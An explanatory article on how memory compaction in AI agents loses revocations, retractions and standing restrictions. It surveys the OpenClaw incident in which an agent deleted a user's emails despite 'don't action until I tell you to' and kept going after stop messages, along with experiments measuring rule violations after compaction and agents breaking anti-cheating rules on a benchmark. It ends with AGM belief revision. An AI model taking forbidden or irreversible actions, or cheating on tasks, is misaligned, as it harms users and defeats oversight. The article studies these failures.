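# How retractions and revoked permissions survive when AI agents compress their memory

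## How agents compress their memory and what a withdrawal is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a mailbox, a bank feed or a command line. Some agents work for days or weeks and take in far more text than the model can read at once. The software around the model therefore replaces old messages with summaries or turns them into brief notes for later sessions. Both are forms of memory compression.

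A withdrawal is any message that takes back an earlier fact or permission. People send them when they change their minds or discover mistakes. A withdrawal survives compression only if the shortened history still includes it in some form. For example, a manager may permit something on Monday and forbid it on Wednesday. If the shortened history contains only Monday's message, the agent will continue to act as if it has permission.

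### The context window and compaction

A language model keeps nothing between one call and the next, so at every step the software sends it the history again: the instructions, the user's messages, the model's own replies, the files it has opened and the results of its tools. The context window limits how much of this the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, now offers windows of a million tokens, and compaction works the same way at that size.

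An agent's history grows quickly. Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, had an agent work through five customer-support tickets. The first step sent the model 1,732 tokens and the seventeenth sent 10,642, because each step repeated nearly everything before it.

Compaction replaces the older part of such a history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. It normally starts when the history reaches a set number of tokens. In Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, the default as of May 2026 is 150,000 tokens and the minimum is 50,000. OpenAI leaves the figure to the developer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps, starts at about three quarters of the window, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*. *Building an internal agent* describes a system that starts at 80 per cent. Developers compact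 a history to save room, and also because, according to Anthropic, models struggle to keep their focus across a very long conversation.

Next, a model writes the summary. In its default prompt, Anthropic tells the model that the raw history may no longer be accessible afterwards and instructs it to "Write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings". The prompt does not mention permissions, restrictions or retractions. Developers can write their own prompt, but it replaces the default completely, so if they request only code snippets and technical decisions, the model is no longer told to record anything else that would be helpful. OpenAI has deprecated custom instructions for compaction and encrypts the result, so developers cannot read the summary to check whether it retains anything from a particular message.

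The summary then replaces the history. Anthropic's interface drops every message before the summary. In Navid's demonstration, one block of text replaced fifteen messages, and the input fell from 5,661 tokens to 2,087.

Other systems keep more. OpenClaw leaves recent messages word for word and stores the full transcript on disk. The internal agent saves the old context as a file that it can search. OpenAI may retain some earlier items, and after automatic compaction it reissues certain settings, such as the output format, at their latest values. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reloads a project's root instruction file (CLAUDE.md) from disk, but rules it picked up from subfolders go into the summary with everything else. Whether an instruction survives can therefore depend as much on where someone wrote it as on what it says.

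### Consolidation into lasting memory

Compaction serves a session that is still running. Consolidation turns past interactions into short entries in a store that lasts across sessions.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes one such process, which the company offers as a research preview. A job reads an existing memory store and 1 to 100 past transcripts, then writes a new store. The job merges duplicates and replaces stale or contradicted entries "with the latest value". It leaves the old store unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

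OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also turns earlier threads into files on the user's computer, working in the background. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it waits until a thread has been idle for some time and skips short sessions. OpenAI advises users not to rely on these files alone to store a rule that must always apply. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT also builds its memory from many past chats and revises entries as time passes.

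### Kinds of withdrawal

A retraction takes back a factual statement. For example, "That account number was wrong" leaves the listener with no number. A retraction that also supplies a new value, such as "The meeting is at three, not at two," is a correction. Corrections are easier to compress because a summary can state the new value and leave out the old one.

A revocation takes back a permission that somebody validly gave, as in "From now on, ask me before you send a reminder." Reminders already sent under that permission remain authorised because it was valid at the time. A retraction takes back information that was wrong from the start, such as an incorrect number, so any conclusions based on it are now in doubt too.

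A permission such as "You may send reminders until Friday" expires without a further message, provided that the date survives. OpenAI gives the example of a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July, which ChatGPT rewrites after the trip to say that the user went. Knowing the current date is enough to make that update, but it wouldn't reveal that an account number was wrong.

A standing restriction, such as "Never delete an email without my approval," limits how the agent may work until someone lifts it. Unlike a revocation, it doesn't take back anything said earlier. If compression drops a restriction, the agent's memory contains nothing on the subject, but if it drops a revocation, the memory may still contain the explicit permission that was revoked.

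### A week of bookkeeping

Suppose an agent keeps the books for a small firm. On Monday the manager lets it send customers payment reminders without asking first. The same day, an email arrives with the account number of a supplier that insists it has already refunded a deposit. On Tuesday the agent finds a payment from that account on the firm's bank statement and concludes that the disputed refund arrived. It stores this as a derived memory, a conclusion drawn from other stored facts.

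On Wednesday the manager writes that the agent must no longer send reminders without being asked, and that the supplier's account number was wrong. The manager does not have the correct number. On Thursday the history reaches the trigger and the software compacts it.

For the permission there are four possible outcomes:

1. The summary contains both the grant and the revocation. The agent has what it needs, as long as the summary shows which came later.
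2. It contains only the revocation. The agent asks before each reminder, which is what the manager wants. At worst it takes the message for a ban on reminders altogether.
3. It contains only the grant. The agent sends reminders unasked, and nothing in its context points to a problem. If the manager asks why, it can quote Monday's message accurately.
4. It contains neither, and the result depends on what the agent does when it has no instruction.

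The third outcome is the dangerous one. The fourth is harmless only if the agent treats any unlisted action as forbidden and asks first. An agent that assumes it may do anything not ruled out will send the reminders. Other parts of the summary may make this more likely. A model could easily mistake a progress line such as "sent 14 reminders on Monday and Tuesday" for a description of the normal routine, even though the line grants no permission.

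A grant can survive when its revocation does not, even though the revocation is newer and some systems keep recent messages intact. The revocation does not stay recent for long, and the grant may be more likely to be kept. If the manager wrote the grant into the project's root CLAUDE.md but revoked it in the chat, Claude Code will reload the grant in full after each compaction, while the revocation depends on the summary. If Monday's session with the grant was long and Wednesday's session with the revocation was only two lines, Codex could turn the first into a memory and skip the second as too short.

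OpenClaw can also drop a revocation before the summarising model reads it. When a history is too long for that model, OpenClaw passes on only a selection. The user's older messages, which OpenClaw's documentation describes as carrying "the asks, decisions and corrections", get a quarter of the space, with at most 2,000 characters each. If they do not all fit, OpenClaw takes a sample spread across the history. Researchers have measured how often compression loses standing restrictions.

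The same four outcomes are possible for the account number, but the consequences differ. If the summary contains both the number and the retraction, the agent can see that it has no valid number and must obtain one. If the summary contains only the number, the agent may pay money into the wrong account and will keep reporting that the disputed transfer arrived.

If only the retraction survives, its usefulness depends on how the summary words it. "The supplier's account number was wrong" does not give the number, so an agent that later comes across the old number cannot recognise it as the wrong one. Summaries do lose this kind of detail. In Navid's demonstration, the first summary included the tracking number that a customer had reported as invalid, but the second mentioned only the complaint. The omission did no harm because the agent had already closed the ticket, but a similar omission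 would matter to the bookkeeper.

Losing both the wrong number and its retraction is harmless only if the agent cannot read an old copy of the number again. The agent still needs a number, and the obvious place to look is the mailbox, where Monday's email remains. The manager's retraction was in the chat, so the email now looks correct. Old copies like this are common. OpenClaw's transcript stays on disk, and Anthropic's consolidation leaves the earlier memory store in place. The return of a withdrawn item from a copy that the withdrawal never reached is called resurrection. Distributed databases prevent it with tombstones, which are markers that stand in for deleted items. A permission can come back in the same way if a memory file still contains Monday's grant.

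Consolidation has another problem with Wednesday's message. Replacing a contradicted entry with the latest value works for a correction, but the manager gave no new value.

Tuesday's conclusion can also remain in memory after everything it was based on is gone. A summary of the current state may well include the sentence "the disputed transfer arrived", which does not mention an account number. Neither the agent nor the manager could tell from that sentence that the conclusion had lost its basis.

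### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known accident that a user has blamed on compaction happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before she pointed it at her real one. According to her post, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

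That is plausible, but it rests on her account alone, and the agent's apology does not help to test it. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Yue had restated the rule in her question, so the agent could have given this answer whether or not the original instruction was still in its context.

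If Yue is right, compaction lost a standing restriction. She had never given the agent permission to delete emails from that inbox, so there was no earlier permission for it to rely on. Her case resembles the fourth outcome above, where the summary leaves the matter out and the agent falls back on its default. An agent that asked whenever it lacked an instruction would have left the emails alone. Leftover instructions to "be proactive" may also have pushed this agent towards acting. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted all the instructions of this kind she could find in its files, but thought she might have missed some.

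Yue then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but the agent kept running commands until she reached the computer and killed its processes. Compaction alone does not explain why these messages failed to stop the agent, because compaction works on the oldest messages in a conversation and these were among the newest. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records both the failed stop commands and the lost instruction.

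The likelier cause is how OpenClaw handled incoming messages. The program treats certain phrases as orders to abort. Test version 2026.2.24, which came just after Yue's post of 23 February, added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the list, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Before then, the program seems to have handled both as ordinary messages. According to a January design document, which survives as OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026) in an offshoot of the project, the default setting collects ordinary messages that arrive during a run and delivers them when it ends. OpenClaw's later documentation describes the same wait for that setting.

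This is an inference, because the release notes do not mention Yue and her settings are unknown. If it is correct, the model had not read her stop messages while it was deleting her emails, so even a perfect summary would not have made it stop when she told it to.

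## How often instructions survive compression

Summer Yue's account does not include the summary her agent was working from, so it cannot show whether compaction caused the deletions in her inbox. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar accident and kept the summaries. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest what to delete, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its software used OpenClaw's summarising prompt to compact the history at 100,000 tokens, before the agent had read the whole mailbox. From then on, a scripted user wrote "Continue" or something similar and never approved a deletion.

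No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In one of those sessions, the agent deleted ten emails after the summary omitted the restriction and changed the task from suggesting deletions to clearing out promotions and spam.

Those 100 sessions come from only 20 histories. Wang and colleagues compacted each history once and continued each summary five times, each time with a different wording of "continue". The restriction survived in five of the 20 summaries, and so in 25 sessions. Losing it clearly raised the risk of deletion. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the restriction and in 2 of the 25 that had kept it. When the user repeated the restriction straight after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

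### From a lost rule to a forbidden action

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the same link with seven models and nine rules. Each session opens with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some ordinary work, the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract draft to an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call has the forbidden effect, so the result does not depend on another model's grading.

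With the rule still in the history, no model broke it in 189 sessions. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of sessions. GLM-5.1 never broke it, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke it in 59 per cent. When Chen ran the sessions without the rule, the models took the action it prohibits 47 per cent of the time, so the rate after compaction was nearly two thirds of the rate with no rule.

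DeepSeek's 59 per cent with the compacted rule is higher than its 37 per cent with no rule. Chen concludes that a compacted rule can be worse than none, because the summary presents the pending request as routine and omits the objection. That would matter a good deal for revoked permissions, but the difference is 16 sessions against 10, too few to rely on.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that omitting a rule from the summary causes violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the full 5,900-token history. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60 per cent of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped.

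Wang and colleagues got a similar result with much longer histories, for six restrictions whose effect they could see directly in an agent's replies and tool calls. Agents that had never received the restriction happened to comply with it 28 per cent of the time. Agents that received it at the start of a 100,000-token history complied 73 per cent of the time, but only 32 per cent after compaction, almost the same as agents that had never received it. Repeating the restriction after the summary raised compliance to nearly 100 per cent. Compliance was only 73 per cent even before compaction, which means that a long history weakens an instruction even if nobody compacts it.

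In ordinary work it is much harder to see a link between losing a rule and breaking it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked for one in two kinds of programming. In the ProgramBench test tasks, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write original code. They also took 44 real sessions between users and coding agents and had a model list the 269 instructions that users gave before a compaction and that still applied.

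In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule after 23 of the 3,940 times a summary omitted it, and after 3 of the 1,040 times a summary included it. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 omitted instructions that became relevant again, and 26 of the 137 included ones. In both cases agents broke the omitted instructions more often, but the numbers are so small that either difference could be chance.

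One reason for the contrast with Chen is that every one of Chen's sessions ends with a request for the forbidden thing, whereas half of the instructions that summaries omitted from the real sessions never became relevant again. Another is that some agents cheat even without compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs on the two main ProgramBench tasks, and in 10 of them it did so before the first compaction. Chen's 30 per cent is therefore an estimate of what happens when a compacted rule is tested, and does not measure how often that happens in practice.

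### How many instructions survive

For a broader measurement, Wang and colleagues built ConPACT, a set of tests for how often compaction keeps a standing restriction. They wrote 15 restrictions, ranging from a ban on opening a confidential folder to a request for metric units. In the standard test, they added one restriction to the user's first message in a history of about 100,000 tokens, had the history compacted, and asked GPT-5.4 whether the summary still stated the restriction. GPT-5.4 agreed with a human checker on all 50 summaries that both judged.

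The histories were of three kinds: agents using tools, agents doing research on the web, and people chatting with ChatGPT. On average, 17 per cent of the restrictions survived. The average hides an enormous range, as these percentages from Wang and colleagues show:

| How the history was compacted | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |
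| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deleting less important words (LLMLingua-2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 17 per cent is the plain mean of these 24 results. It includes two methods that write no summary and could hardly have kept an instruction from the first message. Without them the mean is 23 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini, which worked on histories of 220,000 tokens, averages 50 per cent, and the three open models average 9 per cent.

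OpenClaw's prompt, unlike Anthropic's, has a heading for constraints and preferences. The heading seems to help with tool use and research, but not with chat. The chat histories are also unusual, because Wang and colleagues made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations on related topics, so the restriction had to survive many changes of subject.

Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real coding sessions kept 81 per cent of users' instructions. Several differences lie behind the gap.

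The largest difference is probably the model. In ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues gave every model the same software, tasks and summarising prompt. The average summary by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 17 per cent of the rules, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 91 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Codex was at a disadvantage because it compacted more often, but the choice of model alone can evidently account for most of the gap between 17 and 81 per cent. The real sessions came from Claude Code, so Claude models presumably wrote their summaries.

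The two studies also counted different things. More than a third of the instructions in the real sessions were feature requirements, which describe what to build, and summaries lost only 6 per cent of those. Wang and colleagues exclude such instructions because they define a restriction as something you could remove without changing the task. The closest matches in the real sessions are instructions about how to work and about what to leave alone, of which summaries lost 36 and 37 per cent respectively. ConPACT's results should therefore be compared with the survival rate for these instructions, about 64 per cent, rather than the 81 per cent for all instructions.

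The use of artificial histories explains some of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 restrictions that people had written into real reports of software problems, using the histories of the agents that then worked on those problems. The open models kept between 21 and 29 per cent of these restrictions, which is more than with the artificial histories but still far below 64 per cent. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 per cent. Those restrictions can only have survived because agents repeated them while working, since the user had spoken only once, at the very start.

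Finally, the judges had different standards. Wang and colleagues told theirs to look for a stated instruction, while Salle and colleagues also accepted one that the summary clearly implied. When Salle and colleagues tried a second judge model from another company, the overall loss rose from 19 to 24.5 per cent.

The 17 per cent survival rate shows that small or older models usually lose a restriction the user stated once at the beginning when they reduce a very long history to a few hundred tokens. The 81 per cent rate is closer to what users of a leading coding agent can expect from one compaction, but it comes from 44 sessions and overstates how often prohibitions survive. Neither figure applies to agents in general.

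### Which instructions summaries lose

Instructions survive less often in longer histories because summaries hardly grow with the history. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 533 tokens about a tool-use history of 10,000 tokens and 631 about one of 100,000, so ten times as much material had to fit into roughly the same space. Wang and colleagues found that survival reached about 90 per cent on the shortest tool-use histories and fell as the histories got longer. When Chen instead cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent.

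An instruction is more likely to survive compression if it comes near the end of the history. In tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36 per cent of restrictions from the user's first message, 57 per cent from the middle one and 80 per cent from the last. Wang and colleagues think this is because late restrictions are closer to the request for a summary, which comes at the end. Halving the history supports this explanation, since it raised survival to 59 per cent for the first message and 70 per cent for the middle one, but only to 81 per cent for the last, which was already next to the request.

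Users can make a restriction slightly more likely to survive by changing how they word it. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9 per cent of plainly worded restrictions in tool-use histories and 22 per cent of those that began "This is an important constraint". Saying that the restriction held for the rest of the session raised survival to 18.5 per cent, and doing both raised it to 24 per cent. Repeating the restriction also helped, but most of the gain came in the first ten repetitions and there was almost none after 30.

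Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without knowing what it must leave alone. The agent's own files also preserve much of what the user wanted built, but a file the agent was supposed to leave untouched contains no record of that restriction. The ProgramBench prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the models still dropped them. In ConPACT, too, instructions about how to work survived least often.

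Developers get little warning from test scores that compression has dropped an instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether their software compressed their memory at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000.

Where an instruction sits in the agent's input can matter more than any of this. Chen delivered the same rules in four ways and then compacted the history. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, by 45 when it came from a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message, the block of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The software in Chen's test never summarises that block, so the result shows that excluding a rule from summarisation works, but it does not measure how well models summarise.

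Chen also separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. Each percentage below is the share of 15 sessions that ended in a violation:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looks safe when it works from its own summaries, but it breaks the rule in about half of the sessions when DeepSeek or Claude writes the summaries. Violations depend on both the summarising model and the acting model, although Chen concludes from the GLM result that only the summariser matters. The average violation rate ranges from 9 to 60 per cent across summarisers and from 29 to 55 per cent across acting models, so the summariser matters about twice as much. A developer who tests only the acting model would therefore miss most of the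 risk.

### Summaries of summaries

An agent that works for days compacts its history many times. Each new summary draws on the last one, so once a summary drops a rule, later summaries have nothing to copy it from. In ProgramBench, the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

Part of that rise may come from a change in which models are being averaged. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the averages for late summaries come mainly from the models that lose the most.

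Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, avoided this difficulty by following one set of instructions through a fixed number of rounds. They placed 20 project decisions in a conversation of 88 turns, stating each once. One was to retry a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three, and another was to rule out a popular database because the client had vetoed it. The share of decisions that survived intact was 91 per cent after one compaction, 62 per cent after two and 46 per cent after three. The text also shrank, to a ninth of its original length after the first round and a thirty-first after the third, so the experiment does not separate the effect of repetition from that of having less room. Chen reports that behaviour also worsened, with violations rising from 0 to 78 per cent over four rounds.

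Zahn and Chana ran a similar test on plain facts. They had Claude reduce 2,000 statements about drugs to a summary of about 3,000 characters, then asked it about 20 of them. Claude answered 8 correctly and said it did not have the information for the other 12. The loss across the whole set must be higher than the 60 per cent they report, because the statements averaged about 55 characters and the summary had room for only about 55 of them, or fewer than 3 per cent. Even heavy abbreviation could not have made room for 40 per cent.

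When Claude failed, it admitted the gap every time because someone had asked about the missing fact, but nobody asks an agent about a prohibition it has forgotten. According to Zahn and Chana, the model that had lost project decisions went back to common defaults and carried on with full confidence.

### Losses in lasting memory

Consolidation can keep a statement but lose who said it. Suppose a third party reports that the user lives in Seattle. If the memory entry reads "The user lives in Seattle", it looks the same as it would if the user had said so, and an agent may then change the user's profile because of it. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse, in which a claim survives without the limits that its source placed on its use.

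The researchers wrote 350 pairs of histories. In one history, the user states something directly. In the other, the same claim comes from a source that gives the agent no authority to act, such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion. The researchers tested each of seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from existing memory products. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. It did not occur when GPT-5.5 used one version of Mem0's instructions, but only because that combination stored none of the unauthorised claims.

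The models stored only 26 per cent of the unauthorised claims, but they removed the limits from about two thirds of those they stored. As a result, on average 17.8 per cent of all the unauthorised claims became entries that seemed to carry more authority than they had. In a separate test, agents that received such an entry with no label for its source took an unauthorised action in 50.3 per cent of cases.

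For the bookkeeping agent, this could turn "an email gives this as the supplier's account number" into "this is the supplier's account number". The agent would then have to weigh a later retraction against what looks like an established fact. A permission for a single task could similarly become a general one, although Zhan and colleagues did not test that.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to stored facts over 50 sessions, including facts that the user later changes. Its tests include GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the newest models in any of these studies. The table shows two kinds of failure, as percentages, for six of the ten memory systems. "Missing" is the share of facts that had disappeared from memory by the last session. "Outdated" is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave a version other than the current one.

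| Memory system | Missing, GPT-6-luna | Missing, Haiku 5.5 | Outdated, GPT-6-luna | Outdated, Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Summarize | 56 | 60 | 13 | 35 |
| Consolidating | 97 | 88 | 4 | 13 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 24 | 35 | 22 |
| Search over the raw history | 0 | 0 | 54 | 56 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 0 | 85 | 81 |

Summarize and Consolidating keep rewriting a memory of limited size. Consolidating rarely gives an outdated answer, but it loses nearly all the facts that never changed. The systems that keep everything, by contrast, still hold the old value, and the search often returns it instead of the new one. This is close to resurrection, except that the store also contains the correction. With these two models, notes that the model manages itself do well at both avoiding outdated answers and keeping unchanged facts, though with the much older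 GPT-4o mini they lost 76 per cent of the facts.

A newer model does not always retain more facts. With Consolidating, Haiku 4.5 lost 30 per cent of the facts and Haiku 5.5 lost 88 per cent. Changing models partway through can also increase losses. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Haiku 4.5 after 30 sessions, Consolidating lost 64 percentage points more of its early facts than in matching runs without the change.

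### Why withdrawals may fare differently

None of these six studies includes a case in which a user grants a permission and then revokes it before the agent compacts the history. Wang and colleagues define a restriction as lasting until someone revises or revokes it, but nobody revokes one in their tests. Salle and colleagues used a model to list users' instructions and told it to skip any that the user had already revoked. In Chen's experiments, the only messages that cancel a rule are forged, and they test a defence that keeps rules outside the summary. Zhu and colleagues come closest, but they test corrections rather than bare retractions.

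The results allow some guesses about whether a revocation or the permission it cancels is more likely to survive. The revocation comes later, and later messages survive better. But an agent that uses a permission every day may keep mentioning it, and repetition helps survival, while the manager may state the revocation only once. The type of instruction doesn't make either one clearly more likely to survive. Summaries often lose instructions about what not to do, such as revocations, but they lose instructions about how to work just as often, and Salle and colleagues count the permission "proceed autonomously" among those.

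Some methods that protect restrictions could make agents more likely to act on revoked permissions. Chen found no violations with a method that always keeps the oldest turn of the history, because that turn contained the rule. If the oldest turn grants a permission and a turn in the middle revokes it, the same method keeps the permission and may discard the revocation.

Improving summaries could at first make an agent more likely to remember a permission but not its revocation. Suppose that a summary keeps each instruction with probability *p*, and that the permission and its revocation survive independently. The agent then keeps only the permission with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is 14 per cent when *p* is 17 per cent, 25 per cent when *p* is 50 per cent, and 15 per cent when *p* is 81 per cent. The risk is low when *p* is very low because the summary usually loses the permission too.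 Independence is a strong assumption, since a summary that mentions a permission may well mention its revocation in the same sentence. Testing it would require histories that contain both messages.

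## Giving up a belief without replacing it: AGM belief revision

An agent with perfect memory would still have to work out what to believe after a withdrawal. In the bookkeeping example, the agent must drop the supplier's account number without having a new one and decide what to do about the conclusion it drew from that number. It should keep everything else. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name belief revision. Most of their work starts from the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

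### From legal codes to beliefs

The model grew partly out of work on law that Alchourrón and Makinson did before they worked with Gärdenfors. They studied how a legislature removes a norm from a legal code, which is close to revoking a permission. The legislature can delete a norm that the code states outright, but there may be several ways to remove one that only follows from other rules.

*Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a code with two rules, that Brasilia is the capital of Brazil and that the federal administration must be in the capital. Together they imply that the administration must be in Brasilia, although neither rule states this directly. The legislature then enacts a rule that puts the administration in Rio de Janeiro. The old requirement must now be removed, which means removing the first rule, the second, or both, and nothing in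 the code determines which.

*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) treats removing a statement as an operation on any logical theory, so the same mathematics covers both laws and beliefs.

### Belief sets and three operations

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, a set of sentences *K* that contains all of its own logical consequences, written *K* = Cn(*K*). No real agent draws every consequence of its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi therefore read the set as what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than it actually believes.

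There are three ways to change a belief set:

- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and removes nothing. The result is Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}).
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and adds nothing. The agent stops believing *p* without coming to believe that *p* is false.
- Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever would contradict it.

The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two, with ¬*p* for "not *p*":

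*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Suppose an agent believes that a meeting is at two and learns that it is at three. The agent first gives up the belief that the meeting is not at three, which requires giving up the belief that it is at two. It then adds the belief that the meeting is at three. A correction like this is a revision and takes both steps, while a bare retraction takes only the first.

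The manager's message could call for either revision or contraction. Taken literally, "that number was wrong" means the number is not the supplier's, so the agent could revise by that negation. Pure contraction fits a weaker message, such as "that number might be wrong". *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) develops a logic for such messages, though its version of contraction breaks many of the AGM rules. In its example, Alice believes she locked her office, hears that it might be open, and suspends judgement. Under the Levi identity, revision starts with the same contraction, so the agent faces the same choices on both readings. Contraction also describes the effect of a summary that leaves out both the number and the message withdrawing it.

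### The six postulates

AGM lays down six basic postulates for contraction:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ÷ *p* = Cn(*K* ÷ *p*) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | If *p* ∉ Cn(∅), then *p* ∉ *K* ÷ *p* | The agent no longer believes *p*, unless *p* is a truth of logic. |
| Inclusion | *K* ÷ *p* ⊆ *K* | The agent gains no new beliefs. |
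| Vacuity | If *p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ÷ *p* = *K* | Giving up something the agent did not believe changes nothing. |
| Extensionality | If *p* ↔ *q* ∈ Cn(∅), then *K* ÷ *p* = *K* ÷ *q* | Two logically equivalent wordings of *p* give the same result. |
| Recovery | *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p* | Adding *p* back restores every old belief. |

Recovery is meant to stop the agent from giving up too much. Without it, an agent could satisfy the other five postulates by forgetting everything except the truths of logic each time it gave up a single belief.

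### Contracting by the wrong account number

The bookkeeping agent's beliefs on Tuesday can be written with three letters:

- *a*: the number in Monday's email is the supplier's account number.
- *b*: the bank statement shows a payment from the account with that number.
- *r*: the disputed refund arrived.

The agent also believes that if *a* and *b* are true, so is *r*, and that is how it reached *r*.

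On Wednesday the agent has to give up *a*, the account number. It could keep *r*, its conclusion about the refund, and still satisfy all six postulates, because *b*, *r* and the rule together do not imply *a*.

To find the options, AGM looks at the remainders, which are the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply *a*. With only these three letters there are four:

1. The agent keeps both *b* and *r*.
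2. It keeps *b* and gives up *r*, but still believes that *r* is true exactly if *a* is.
3. It keeps *r* and gives up *b*, but still believes that *b* is true exactly if *a* is.
4. It gives up both, but still believes that each is true exactly if *a* is.

The manager wouldn't want any of these. The second comes closest, but it leaves the agent believing that if the refund arrived, the number must have been right, even though the supplier could have paid from another account.

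The solution in the 1985 paper is partial meet contraction. A selection function, γ, picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps only what they have in common. In symbols, *K* ÷ *p* = ⋂γ(*K* ⊥ *p*), where *K* ⊥ *p* is the set of remainders. If the bookkeeper selects the first two, it keeps the bank statement and the rule and has no opinion on the number or the refund, which is a sensible result. If it selected all four, it would lose the bank statement too.

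Alchourrón and colleagues proved that every partial meet contraction of a belief set satisfies all six postulates, and that every operation satisfying all six is a partial meet contraction. The postulates therefore allow both the sensible answer and one in which the agent goes on believing in the refund, and the selection determines which one results.

Gärdenfors proposed choosing with an ordering he called epistemic entrenchment. The more useful a belief is in inquiry and deliberation, the more entrenched it is, and the agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. When the agent contracts by *p*, it keeps an old belief *q* only if "*p* or *q*" is more entrenched than *p* alone. The bank statement supports *b* independently of *a*, so "*a* or *b*" is more entrenched than *a*, and the agent keeps *b*. The agent's only reason to believe *r* was the account number, so "*a* or *r*" is no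 more entrenched than *a*, and the agent gives up *r*.

This gives the right result, but only because the ordering reflects where each belief came from. A belief set does not contain that information, since *b* and *r* are just two of its members. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain such orderings from users or data. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) notes the same gap for revision, where the postulates allow a range of results and something outside logic has to pick one.

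### Recovery and its critics

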